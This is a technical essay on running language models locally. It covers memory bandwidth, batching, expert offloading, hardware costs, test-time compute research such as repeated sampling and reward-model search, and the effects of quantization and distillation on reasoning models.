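LMSYS ran Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits on the Spark. One stream produced 20.5 tokens a second, and 32 simultaneous streams produced 368 in total, or 11.5 each. Total throughput therefore rose 18-fold, less than the linear scaling the review describes, which would have given 656 tokens a second. The gain is still large for a machine the owner already has, raising output from 1.8 million tokens a day to 32 million.

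How much a machine gains from running many attempts at once depends on its balance of arithmetic and bandwidth. Willison quotes 100 trillion operations a second for the Spark and 26 trillion for the M3 Ultra. If both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, b* is about 370 for the Spark, similar to an H100, and about 32 for the M3 Ultra. The M3 Ultra is therefore better for a single long chain of thought, while the Spark gains more from parallel attempts.

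Mixture-of-experts models complicate this. Each token uses only a few of the blocks of parameters known as experts, and different streams may need different ones. If each stream picks its experts at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that the machine has to read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. K2.6 uses 8 of 384, so s is 48. One stream reads 2% of the experts and eight streams read 15.5%, so the machine reads 7.4 times as much to write eight times as many tokens. It saves almost nothing on that part of the model. A server with 247 streams reads nearly all the experts but shares them among so many tokens that the reading per token falls to about a fifth.

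In practice, small batches seem to do better than this. The forum post reports tests of four mixture-of-experts models on a Spark with eight requests at once. Three of them produced between 289 and 313 tokens a second in total, about four to five and a half times their speed with one request. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, only about doubled its speed. All eight requests used the same prompt, so they probably needed many of the same experts, as would parallel attempts at one problem. According to the post, the totals varied by 30% between identical runs. The gain also depended on the software. With Ollama, the total speed was no higher with eight requests than with one, because it didn't batch them.

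Memory limits how many attempts can run in parallel. Eight copies of the 33 GB cache would take 262 GB, twice what a Spark has, before counting the parameters. Attempts at the same problem can share the cache for the prompt, but not for the text each one generates. Batching also doesn't speed up a single chain of thought.

### A mathematics benchmark at home speed

A machine that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces 50 × 86,400 = 4.3 million tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives token counts for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached about the same score with 5 million.

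At 50 tokens a second, 43 million tokens would take ten days and 5 million would take 28 hours. Neither model can run on a home machine, because OpenAI has not released their parameters. The example therefore tests only speed and does not show whether a model that fits on local hardware could get 27%.

Here is how long the same numbers of tokens would take at speeds that testers have measured with downloadable models:

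| Model and machine | Tokens per second | 5 million tokens | 43 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, DGX Spark | 4.4 | 13 days | 113 days |
| Gemma 3 27B, DGX Spark | 10.8 | 5.3 days | 46 days |
| gpt-oss-120b, DGX Spark | 41 | 34 hours | 12 days |
| gpt-oss-20b, RTX 5090 | 205 | 7 hours | 2.4 days |
| Eight streams together, DGX Spark | about 300 | 4.6 hours | 40 hours |

The last row is a fair comparison for a benchmark, because the problems are independent and the machine can work on eight at a time. It would be wrong for a single proof that needs 5 million sequential tokens. Long contexts would also slow generation in every row, by an amount that depends on the model's cache.

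The drop from 43 million to 5 million tokens may exaggerate how much the waiting time would fall. Epoch estimates that the cost of getting the score fell only about threefold, because OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2. Prices depend on more than model size, but if the newer model did have to read nearly three times as much memory for each token, the same machine would write about 17 tokens a second. The 28 hours would then become a little over three days, which is still a third of the time o4-mini's tokens would take.

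The number of tokens matters about as much as the hardware. A faster machine would need more than eight times the bandwidth to cut the time from ten days to 28 hours, and OpenAI cut the number of tokens by that factor in eight months. If developers of downloadable models make similar cuts, owners of old machines will benefit without buying anything.

### Models larger than the machine's memory

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at each step, so a machine can keep the most-used ones in fast memory and fetch the others from slower memory. This technique, called offloading, works if the machine can fetch the missing parameters quickly enough.

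Strata, a hobbyist project, runs a 125-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on an RTX 5070, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory. The model has 24,576 small experts, and each token needs only ten of them. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts on the card, the full set in the computer's ordinary memory, and a 29 GB lookup table on the solid-state drive. The PC needs at least 32 GB of ordinary memory and 80 GB of storage. The project claims a speed of 50 to 90 tokens a second. A Hackaday writer got the software working after some trouble but didn't publish a speed measurement. The writer found the model better at questions about code than at facts about Hackaday.

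Colibrì runs GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, on a laptop. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* that it needed only 25 GB of memory. The 1.5 TB in the title is the model's size at 16 bits, but Colibrì uses a 4-bit version of about 380 GB. Its developer, who goes by vforno, explained in *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer* that about 10 GB of parameters used for every token stay in memory, while 370 GB of experts stay on the drive. Each token needs about 11 GB of those experts. The developer's laptop generated about 0.1 tokens a second.

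*Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, an independent test by Sleeping Robots, reports 0.28 to 0.42 tokens a second on a better machine, with 128 GB of memory and a drive that could read 3 GB a second. The bandwidth formula gives a similar figure if the drive's speed replaces the memory's, since 3 GB a second divided by 11 GB a token is 0.27 tokens a second. The match is close partly by luck. Well over half of the experts needed were already in memory, which saved time, but the processor's arithmetic took about as long as waiting for the drive. The best result came from skipping experts that contributed little to a token. Speculative decoding slowed the model at every setting tested, because checking extra guesses meant loading extra experts. Each run produced only 24 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about long answers.

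At 0.42 tokens a second, 5 million tokens would take 138 days and 43 million would take more than three years. Another user reported 1.1 tokens a second on the same kind of machine, with a faster drive and more time for the software to learn which experts to keep in memory. At that speed, 5 million tokens would take 53 days. The same tester's machine ran Qwen3.5-27B, which fits entirely in memory, at 5.4 tokens a second.

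Willison (2026) relayed other hobbyists' reports of running Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter predecessor of K2.6, on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. Offloading to a drive lets someone run a very large model if they need only a short answer and can wait overnight for it. At 0.42 tokens a second, eight hours gives about 12,000 tokens, which is enough for one moderately long chain of thought but too few for almost anything that depends on millions of tokens. Offloading to ordinary memory, as Strata does, is far more useful, but the owner has to buy that memory.

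### What the machines cost

In October 2026, mainstream machines designed for local AI usually offered at most 128 GB of memory. Engadget lists the DGX Spark at $3,999, which seems to be its 2025 launch price. RTX Spark laptops, a new range built around an NVIDIA chip, have up to 128 GB shared between the processor and graphics chip. They cost up to $6,000, according to *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026). Ackerman had just attended an NVIDIA event for the laptops and also writes for Micro Center, a computer retailer. He thinks such machines may pay for themselves as subscriptions to cloud models get more expensive or allow less use.

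A shortage of memory chips has made all this more expensive. Engadget puts a 32 GB kit of ordinary DDR5 memory at $434. At that price, 128 GB would cost about $1,700 and the 600 GB for Kimi K2.6 more than $8,000, for the memory alone. The evidence on how fast prices have risen is anecdotal. In the online discussion of Colibrì, one person said the price of a 32 GB pair of memory sticks rose from $399 to $475 while it was in a shopping cart. The same person said a used server with a terabyte of memory cost about $10,000, compared with $4,000 to $5,000 a couple of years earlier. Such a server could hold K2.6, but another commenter, who had spent half as much on a machine for coding models, called the experience "a huge disappointment".

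Expensive memory hurts home users more than data centers, even if both pay the same price per gigabyte. A home user has to buy enough memory to hold the whole model, and often uses it for only one stream. In Erdil's DeepSeek-V3 example, 247 streams share the parameters.

The cost of a local token therefore depends mostly on how much the machine is used. If a $3,999 Spark generated 50 tokens a second day and night for three years, the hardware would cost about 85 cents per million tokens, before electricity. At an hour a day over the same period, the hardware would cost about $20 per million.

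## Experiments on extra thinking by small models

A home machine that runs day and night produces tokens cheaply, but only from a model that fits in its memory. Home users can get the best performance this way only if a small model that thinks for longer can match a larger one. Researchers have tested this since before the first reasoning models, mostly on mathematics and programming. Extra thinking works best when the small model already solves a problem sometimes and something can check its answers.

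### The exchange rate between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated for Epoch AI how much extra inference makes up for a cheaper training run. They drew on five techniques, including repeated sampling, chains of thought and the kind of tree search used in AlphaGo Zero. Their estimates depend on the task:

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra compute per answer |
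|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | about 10× | 10–100× |
| Reasoning in sequence, or tasks that split into easier parts | about 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

They had seen the trade in the last row only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, and didn't expect many economically important tasks to be like that.

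A local user cares more about a model's size than about its training compute. Under the usual recipe of the time, developers increased parameters and training data in proportion, so training compute grew with the square of the parameter count. Replacing a dense 405-billion-parameter model with a 27-billion-parameter one, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, therefore cuts size by a factor of 15 and training compute by a factor of 225. On these estimates, extra inference could close a gap that large only where answers are easy to check. Developers now train small models on far more text than under the old recipe, so the real gap in training compute is often narrower.

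Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the exchange rate against newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while the best trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for ordinary language tasks. The comparison is observational, and the two groups contain models from different developers and dates, so better training methods may explain some of the difference.

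### Hard problems and the larger model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024), published a month before OpenAI announced o1, compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The small model was Google's PaLM 2-S\*, and the test was 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned the small model to revise its own answers. They also trained a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct, and used it to guide a search for solutions.

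They gave both sides the same total compute, counting training as well as inference. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token. If the small model spends everything it saves on inference, the compute it can use per answer goes up by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1) · D_train / D_inference

where D_train is the number of training tokens and D_inference is the number of tokens the model writes over its lifetime. With M = 14, a lightly used model (D_inference = 0.16 × D_train) gets about 258 times its normal compute per answer. A heavily used one (D_inference = 22 × D_train) gets only about 16 times.

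When lightly used, the small model usually outperformed the larger one on easy and medium problems. The larger model usually did better under heavy use or on the hardest problems, where extra inference helped very little at any budget.

Someone who downloads a model is closer to the heavy-use case, because training is already done and the compute saved by training a smaller model can't be spent on extra tokens. Without training in the comparison, the small model can generate 14 times as many tokens as the larger one for the same compute. A home user who is willing to wait can generate even more, but that doesn't help much with the hardest problems if extra tokens have stopped improving the answers.

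The experiment also favored the small model in two ways. The larger model answered each question only once, although it could have used extra inference too. And the team chose the best method for each level of difficulty, but didn't count the compute used to estimate that difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question.

### A 1B model against a 405B model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim for small models in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The small models either wrote many full solutions for a reward model to rank, or built solutions step by step while the reward model discarded weak steps. The large models wrote one chain of thought per problem.

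| Model | Method | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | one chain | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | search | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | search, budget of 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one chain | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | search | 95.2 | 83.3 |

The 1B model beat the 405B model by only four problems out of 500 on MATH-500. On the AIME, it solved three problems, fewer than it had with a smaller budget, while the 405B model solved seven. The 3B result is more convincing because that model won on both tests. The 7B model beat DeepSeek-R1 by about one problem on the AIME but trailed it on MATH-500, although according to the abstract it won on both.

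The reward model takes up memory too. With one answer per problem, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.8% on MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 83.8%. With search, the 7B model reached 91.0%, almost level with the 72B model's 91.8%, but the reward model guiding it had 72 billion parameters. At 4 bits, those parameters take 36 GB, more than any gaming card holds. With a 7B reward model, which fits on a gaming card alongside it, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 88.0%, higher than the 72B model's single-answer score.

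On the AIME, the same 7B model reached only 36.7% even with the 72B reward model. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 63.3% with one chain and no search. Training a small model to reason therefore helped far more on hard problems than searching with one that hadn't been trained that way. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models often worked badly with models they hadn't been built for, and some did worse than a simple majority vote.

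### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, a 95% chance of success requires about k = 3/p attempts. The last column below assumes 1,000 tokens per attempt and uses the DGX Spark's measured output of about 32 million tokens a day with an 8B model and 32 parallel streams.

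| Success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Attempts for 95% | Time on a Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | nearly 100% | 29 | about a minute |
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | 299 | 14 minutes |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | 2,995 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 3 million | 94 days |

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it will probably solve it in an afternoon of repeated attempts if something can pick out the correct answer. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the same method takes three months. If its chance of success is zero, more attempts don't help.

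In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. All eight models in the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

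On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% when given 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed per attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Even a bug with a 1% chance per attempt would have had a 92% chance of being fixed. Most of the remaining 44% must therefore have had success rates well below 1%. An average score does not show this difference between problems a model sometimes solves and those it almost never does.

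Brown and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B and 70B equal amounts of inference compute, so the smaller model made more attempts. The 8B model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematical word problems. On CodeContests, the 70B model was almost always better.

### When the checker is wrong

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts gives a correct answer, but a user still has to identify which one is correct. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the 8B model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting fails here because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common one.

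A proof checker solves the problem of selection completely, because any proof it accepts is correct. Most software has only a limited set of tests, which a wrong program can pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that such false positives limit accuracy at any budget. Suppose that an attempt is correct with probability c, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability f. If the user keeps sampling until something passes, the chance that it is right is

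c / (c + f)

assuming that correct programs always pass. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With c = 5% and f = 2%, the limit is 71%, so a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead even if the weaker one has unlimited free compute.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by running much more thorough hidden tests on programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two simple coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often. In many cases, a weaker model's program that had passed the ordinary tests was still less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

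More attempts can even make the outcome worse if a hidden bug harms the user. Easy problems yield a passing program within the first few tries. Problems that need many tries tend to be hard, and a larger share of their passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as +1 and a wrong program that passed as anything from 0 to −8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it was sometimes zero.

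The models were from 2024 or earlier, and the problems were short exercises. Better tests reduce f and raise the limit, so someone running a small model at home may gain more from writing another twenty tests than from running the model for another night. The study used tests written by people, so its results don't show how well the method works when a model writes both the solutions and the tests.

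### Counting memory traffic

Most of these comparisons measure compute in arithmetic operations, which makes a 4B model's tokens look 3.5 times cheaper than a 14B model's. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that this overestimates small models, because it leaves out the cost of reading the KV cache. Leaving out smaller terms, the cost of one chain of thought in their model is

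cost ≈ 2·P·L + I·D·L²

where P is the number of active parameters, L is the number of tokens written, D is the size of the cache per token, and I converts memory reading into an equivalent amount of arithmetic. The second term grows with the square of the length, so a chain twice as long needs four times as much cache reading.

Small models have surprisingly large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B's parameters take up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same number of tokens takes up only 8 GB. If only the parameters count, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14B model takes the same resources as generating 24,000 with a 4B model. Under the Kinetics model, which also counts the cache, it takes the same resources as generating only 9,000.

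The researchers then looked for the combination of model and chain length that gave the best accuracy on AIME problems for each budget. For Qwen3 models below 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model improved accuracy more than using the same resources for longer chains or more attempts. Only the 14B and 32B models benefited from chains longer than 10,000 tokens. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. Using the best combination cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

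These thresholds assume a busy server, where batching shares each read of the parameters among so many requests that it adds almost nothing per token. Sadhukhan and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to local machines, where smaller models may be a better choice. Their cache figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Over a chain of 32,000 tokens, the cache averages half its final size. With parameters at 4 bits, a home machine running a single stream reads about 2 GB per token for Qwen3-0.6B and 20 GB for Qwen3-32B, or ten times as much. On the busy server, only the caches count, at 1.75 GB and 4 GB, so the larger model needs little more than twice as much data per token.

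A home user who runs many attempts in parallel has memory needs more like a server's, because each attempt needs its own cache. The 0.6B model fits on a phone, but thirty-two long chains from it would need 112 GB of cache, nearly all the memory of a Spark.

The thresholds do little to prevent local use. At 4 bits each, the parameters of a 14B model take 7 GB, which fits on a modest gaming card. Kinetics is therefore a stronger argument against very small models than against home machines. Sadhukhan and colleagues also found that sparse attention, in which the model reads only the most relevant parts of its cache at each step, removes much of the penalty. With it, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models became good choices over a wider range of budgets.

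Parallel attempts also save time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning chains with majority voting in a 32B reasoning model on MATH-500. Longer chains used fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the model generated all the attempts at once.

### Small errors over many steps

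Many valuable tasks consist of a long series of steps, each depending on the last. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step can complete a 69-step task 50% of the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete a 693-step task at the same rate. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

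Repeating the whole task does little to help the weaker model. The 99.9% model completes all 1,000 steps 37% of the time, so seven attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. The 99% model succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and would need roughly 69,000 for the same chance. Checking each step helps far more. If a checker catches every error and the 99% model retries each failed step once, its error rate falls to 0.01% per step, and it completes the task 90% of the time with only about 1% more work.

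Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long but very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first step. Without thinking, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and combining parallel answers from a small model didn't reproduce the benefit of size.

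Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula leaves out. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and models made more errors when the record contained more. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that think before answering did not. Thinking also let models do longer tasks in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

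A longer chain of thought can therefore let a model do more without adding parameters. The test is artificial, since any model with a code tool could add the numbers perfectly. It measures only the ability to carry out a known plan, but a small model working at home on a real project also has to make the plan.

### Two current models that fit at home

Extra inference has replaced model size most successfully on short-answer competition mathematics, formal proofs, and programs with good tests. Its limits are clearest when a model almost never solves the problem, or when small errors build up unnoticed over many steps. Results for current models don't divide quite so neatly by subject. Ruiloba Portilla compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day and can both run locally. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train.

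Ruiloba Portilla plotted each model's scores at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The larger model scored higher at every token budget on every benchmark shown. It also generally gained more per additional token on harder benchmarks. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much per token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. Each estimate of gain per token uses only three settings, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

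Based on tests by LMSYS and Ollama, an RTX 5090 running gpt-oss-20b generates tokens five times as fast as a Spark running gpt-oss-120b. On SciCode, that speed would roughly cancel the larger model's advantage in gains per token, but the smaller model would stay behind because it starts from a lower score.

The smaller model can't keep improving indefinitely by using more tokens either. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, which cover a wider set of models, scores flattened beyond some number of tokens for models released in every half-year, and the runs that used the most tokens usually didn't score highest. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peaked has grown over time, so newer small models may be able to benefit from more of the tokens a home machine can generate overnight.

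## Experiments on compressing and distilling reasoning models

Developers can use quantization or distillation to fit more of a large model's ability into a small amount of memory. The resulting model still has to write a long chain of thought to solve a hard problem, so a flaw that hardly matters in a short answer could spoil a long one.

### How rounding saves memory

Take a group of five weights from a model: −0.45, −0.20, 0.05, 0.22 and 0.60. A code of b bits can have 2^b values, so the software places that many evenly spaced levels between the smallest weight and the largest. The distance between levels is

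s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Four bits give 16 levels, so the step size is s = 1.05 / 15 = 0.07. The software rounds each weight to the nearest level and stores only that level's number. For example, −0.20 is 0.25 above the minimum of −0.45, or 3.6 steps, so it is stored as 4. When the model runs, the software converts the 4 back to −0.45 + 4 × 0.07 = −0.17.

| Original weight | After 4 bits (s = 0.07) | After 3 bits (s = 0.15) | After 2 bits (s = 0.35) |
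|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each bit removed slightly more than doubles the step. At two bits, −0.20 and 0.05 have become the same number.

One unusually large weight can do similar damage. If the last weight were 6.00, the four-bit step would be 0.43, and −0.20 and 0.05 would round to the same value even at four bits. Software therefore gives each small group of weights, commonly 128, its own scale. A 16-bit scale for a group that size adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. Better methods also reduce the harm from rounding. AWQ rescales the weights that affect the output most so that they round more accurately, and GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to make up for errors in the ones it has.

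Software can round the KV cache in the same way, but this is harder. A developer compresses the weights once and can test the result before publishing it. The cache doesn't exist until the model runs, so the software has to round new keys and values as the model generates text, and later tokens depend on the rounded copies. Compressing the weights saves a fixed amount of memory, while compressing the cache saves more as the text gets longer. Some systems also round activations, the intermediate results of the model's calculations. This speeds up arithmetic, which helps a busy server more than a home machine.

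### Four bits and below

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, compressed reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and another was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model trained by reinforcement learning. The five benchmarks covered science, programming and mathematics, from primary-school problems (GSM8K) to 120 AIME problems. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, for the better of the two methods they tried in each case.

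| Model | Score at 16 bits (%) | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −10.7 | −1.3 | −11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | +0.6 | −4.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.9 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | −0.1 | −2.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 |

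A few scores went up, but rounding is unlikely to make a model better, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Clear losses start at three bits and are worst for the smallest model.

Average losses also understate the loss on harder problems, which are the main reason people run reasoning models. When the researchers stored the weights, activations and cache of the distilled 32B model at four bits each, its score fell by 4.2 points on the AIME problems and 1.4 on MATH-500, and did not change on GSM8K.

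The choice of quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. With a 4-bit cache, the 7B model lost 1.7 points under one method, but its average score fell from 63.3% to 6.3% under another. Liu, Sun and colleagues traced the larger drop to a few huge numbers in the layers that produce the model's keys and values. The method that failed on the 7B model worked well on the 14B and 32B models.

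They also concluded that models trained by reinforcement learning tolerate quantization worse than distilled ones. At three bits per weight, using the AWQ quantization method, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on the AIME problems, compared with 10 for the distilled 32B model. But their tables show that with another method, GPTQ, QwQ lost less than one point and the distilled model lost four. The conclusion looks weak, at least for quantized weights.

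With 4-bit weights or a 4-bit cache, the models' answers were about as long as before compression. At 3 bits the answers were longer, especially from the 1.5B model. A compressed model could make up for its lower precision by thinking longer, but a home user would then lose some of the speed gained from having fewer bytes to read.

The researchers also forced models to keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever one tried to stop. Accuracy generally improved, though less for the compressed models than for the originals, and it fell when the chains of reasoning became too long. The researchers suspect that rounding errors build up over the text. If they are right, a quantized model will gain less from hours of extra thinking than we would expect from its ordinary scores. The study capped answers at 32,768 tokens, so it did not test the much longer history of an agent's run.

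Even with these losses, quantization is usually worthwhile for someone with limited memory. At three bits per weight, the two 32B models each took about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as the 7B model at 16 bits, but scored around 17 points higher on the programming benchmark.

### A 27B model at about one bit per weight

In July 2026 PrismML, a company founded by researchers from Caltech, released two extremely compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. Each weight in the smaller version is −1 or +1, multiplied by a 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights, for a total of 1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per weight. The larger, ternary version also allows zero, so each weight takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits plus its share of the scale, or about 1.71 bits. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the smaller version is the first model of its class to run on a phone.

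The table combines scores from the announcement and from PrismML's download page, *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, which also covers two ordinary compressed versions of the same model. The average is over 15 benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Bits per weight | Size (GB) | Mathematics | Coding | Tool calling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 54 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
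| Ordinary "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 | (not given) | (not given) | (not given) | 85.0 |
| Ordinary "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 | (not given) | (not given) | (not given) | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 | 91.7 | 81.9 | 66.0 | 76.1 |

The ordinary 4-bit version scored almost as well as the original, which agrees with the earlier study. The ordinary 2-bit version fell from 93% to 58% on the 2026 AIME. A casual user might miss this failure, because the 2-bit version still scored 89% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, compared with 93% for the original.

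PrismML describes mathematics and coding as "nearly untouched" in Bonsai, which understates the damage to the 1-bit version. Its error rate rose by a similar factor in mathematics (1.8, from 4.7% to 8.3%) and in tool calling (1.7, from 20% to 34%). Mathematics looks less affected because the original model's score was already close to perfect and because the category includes easy tests. The ternary version did slightly better than the original on GSM8K, but its error rate nearly doubled on the 2026 AIME.

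The absolute loss matters much more for an agent that must complete many tasks in a row. If these scores were success rates on independent tasks, the original would complete ten tool-calling tasks in a row 11% of the time, and the 1-bit version 1.6% of the time. The larger drop in the ternary version's tool-calling score was on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, from 82.9 to 73.6. PrismML acknowledges on the download page that long coding jobs across many files are not yet a strength of this release.

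*Bonsai 27B*, a set of personal notes on the model, points out that all these scores are the developer's own. It recommends testing tool calls rigorously before relying on them in an agent. In an outside check described in LM Studio Community's *Bonsai-27B-GGUF*, the 1-bit version made several tool calls at once and completed a three-stage job. The check confirms that tool calling works but doesn't measure how often it fails.

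Smaller files don't guarantee faster answers either. According to the personal notes, several people got no more speed from Bonsai than from a 4-bit version, because unpacking the compressed weights takes time. Once the weights are this small, the cache also becomes a large part of the total memory use. With 100,000 tokens of context, the ternary version needs 14.7 GB in practice, of which the weights take only about 7 GB. Storing the cache at four bits reduces the total to 10.1 GB, and PrismML says the loss in quality is close to zero.

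### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the best-known example of distillation, which began with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. R1-Zero learned to check and reconsider its work, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek added some prepared examples to start from, supervised training, and rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many answers and keeps only the good ones.

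DeepSeek then used about 800,000 selected samples of R1's output to train existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. This kind of training minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the t-th token of R1's solution, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading everything before it. The student learns to continue R1's text the way R1 did, including the false starts and corrections.

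The R1 students learn to write long chains of thought, whereas distillation in AlphaGo Zero trained a network on the results of a search so that it could play well without searching. Distillation gives a home user a reasoning model that fits in memory, but the model still generates thousands of tokens for each hard answer.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives these scores for R1 and its Qwen students:

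| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
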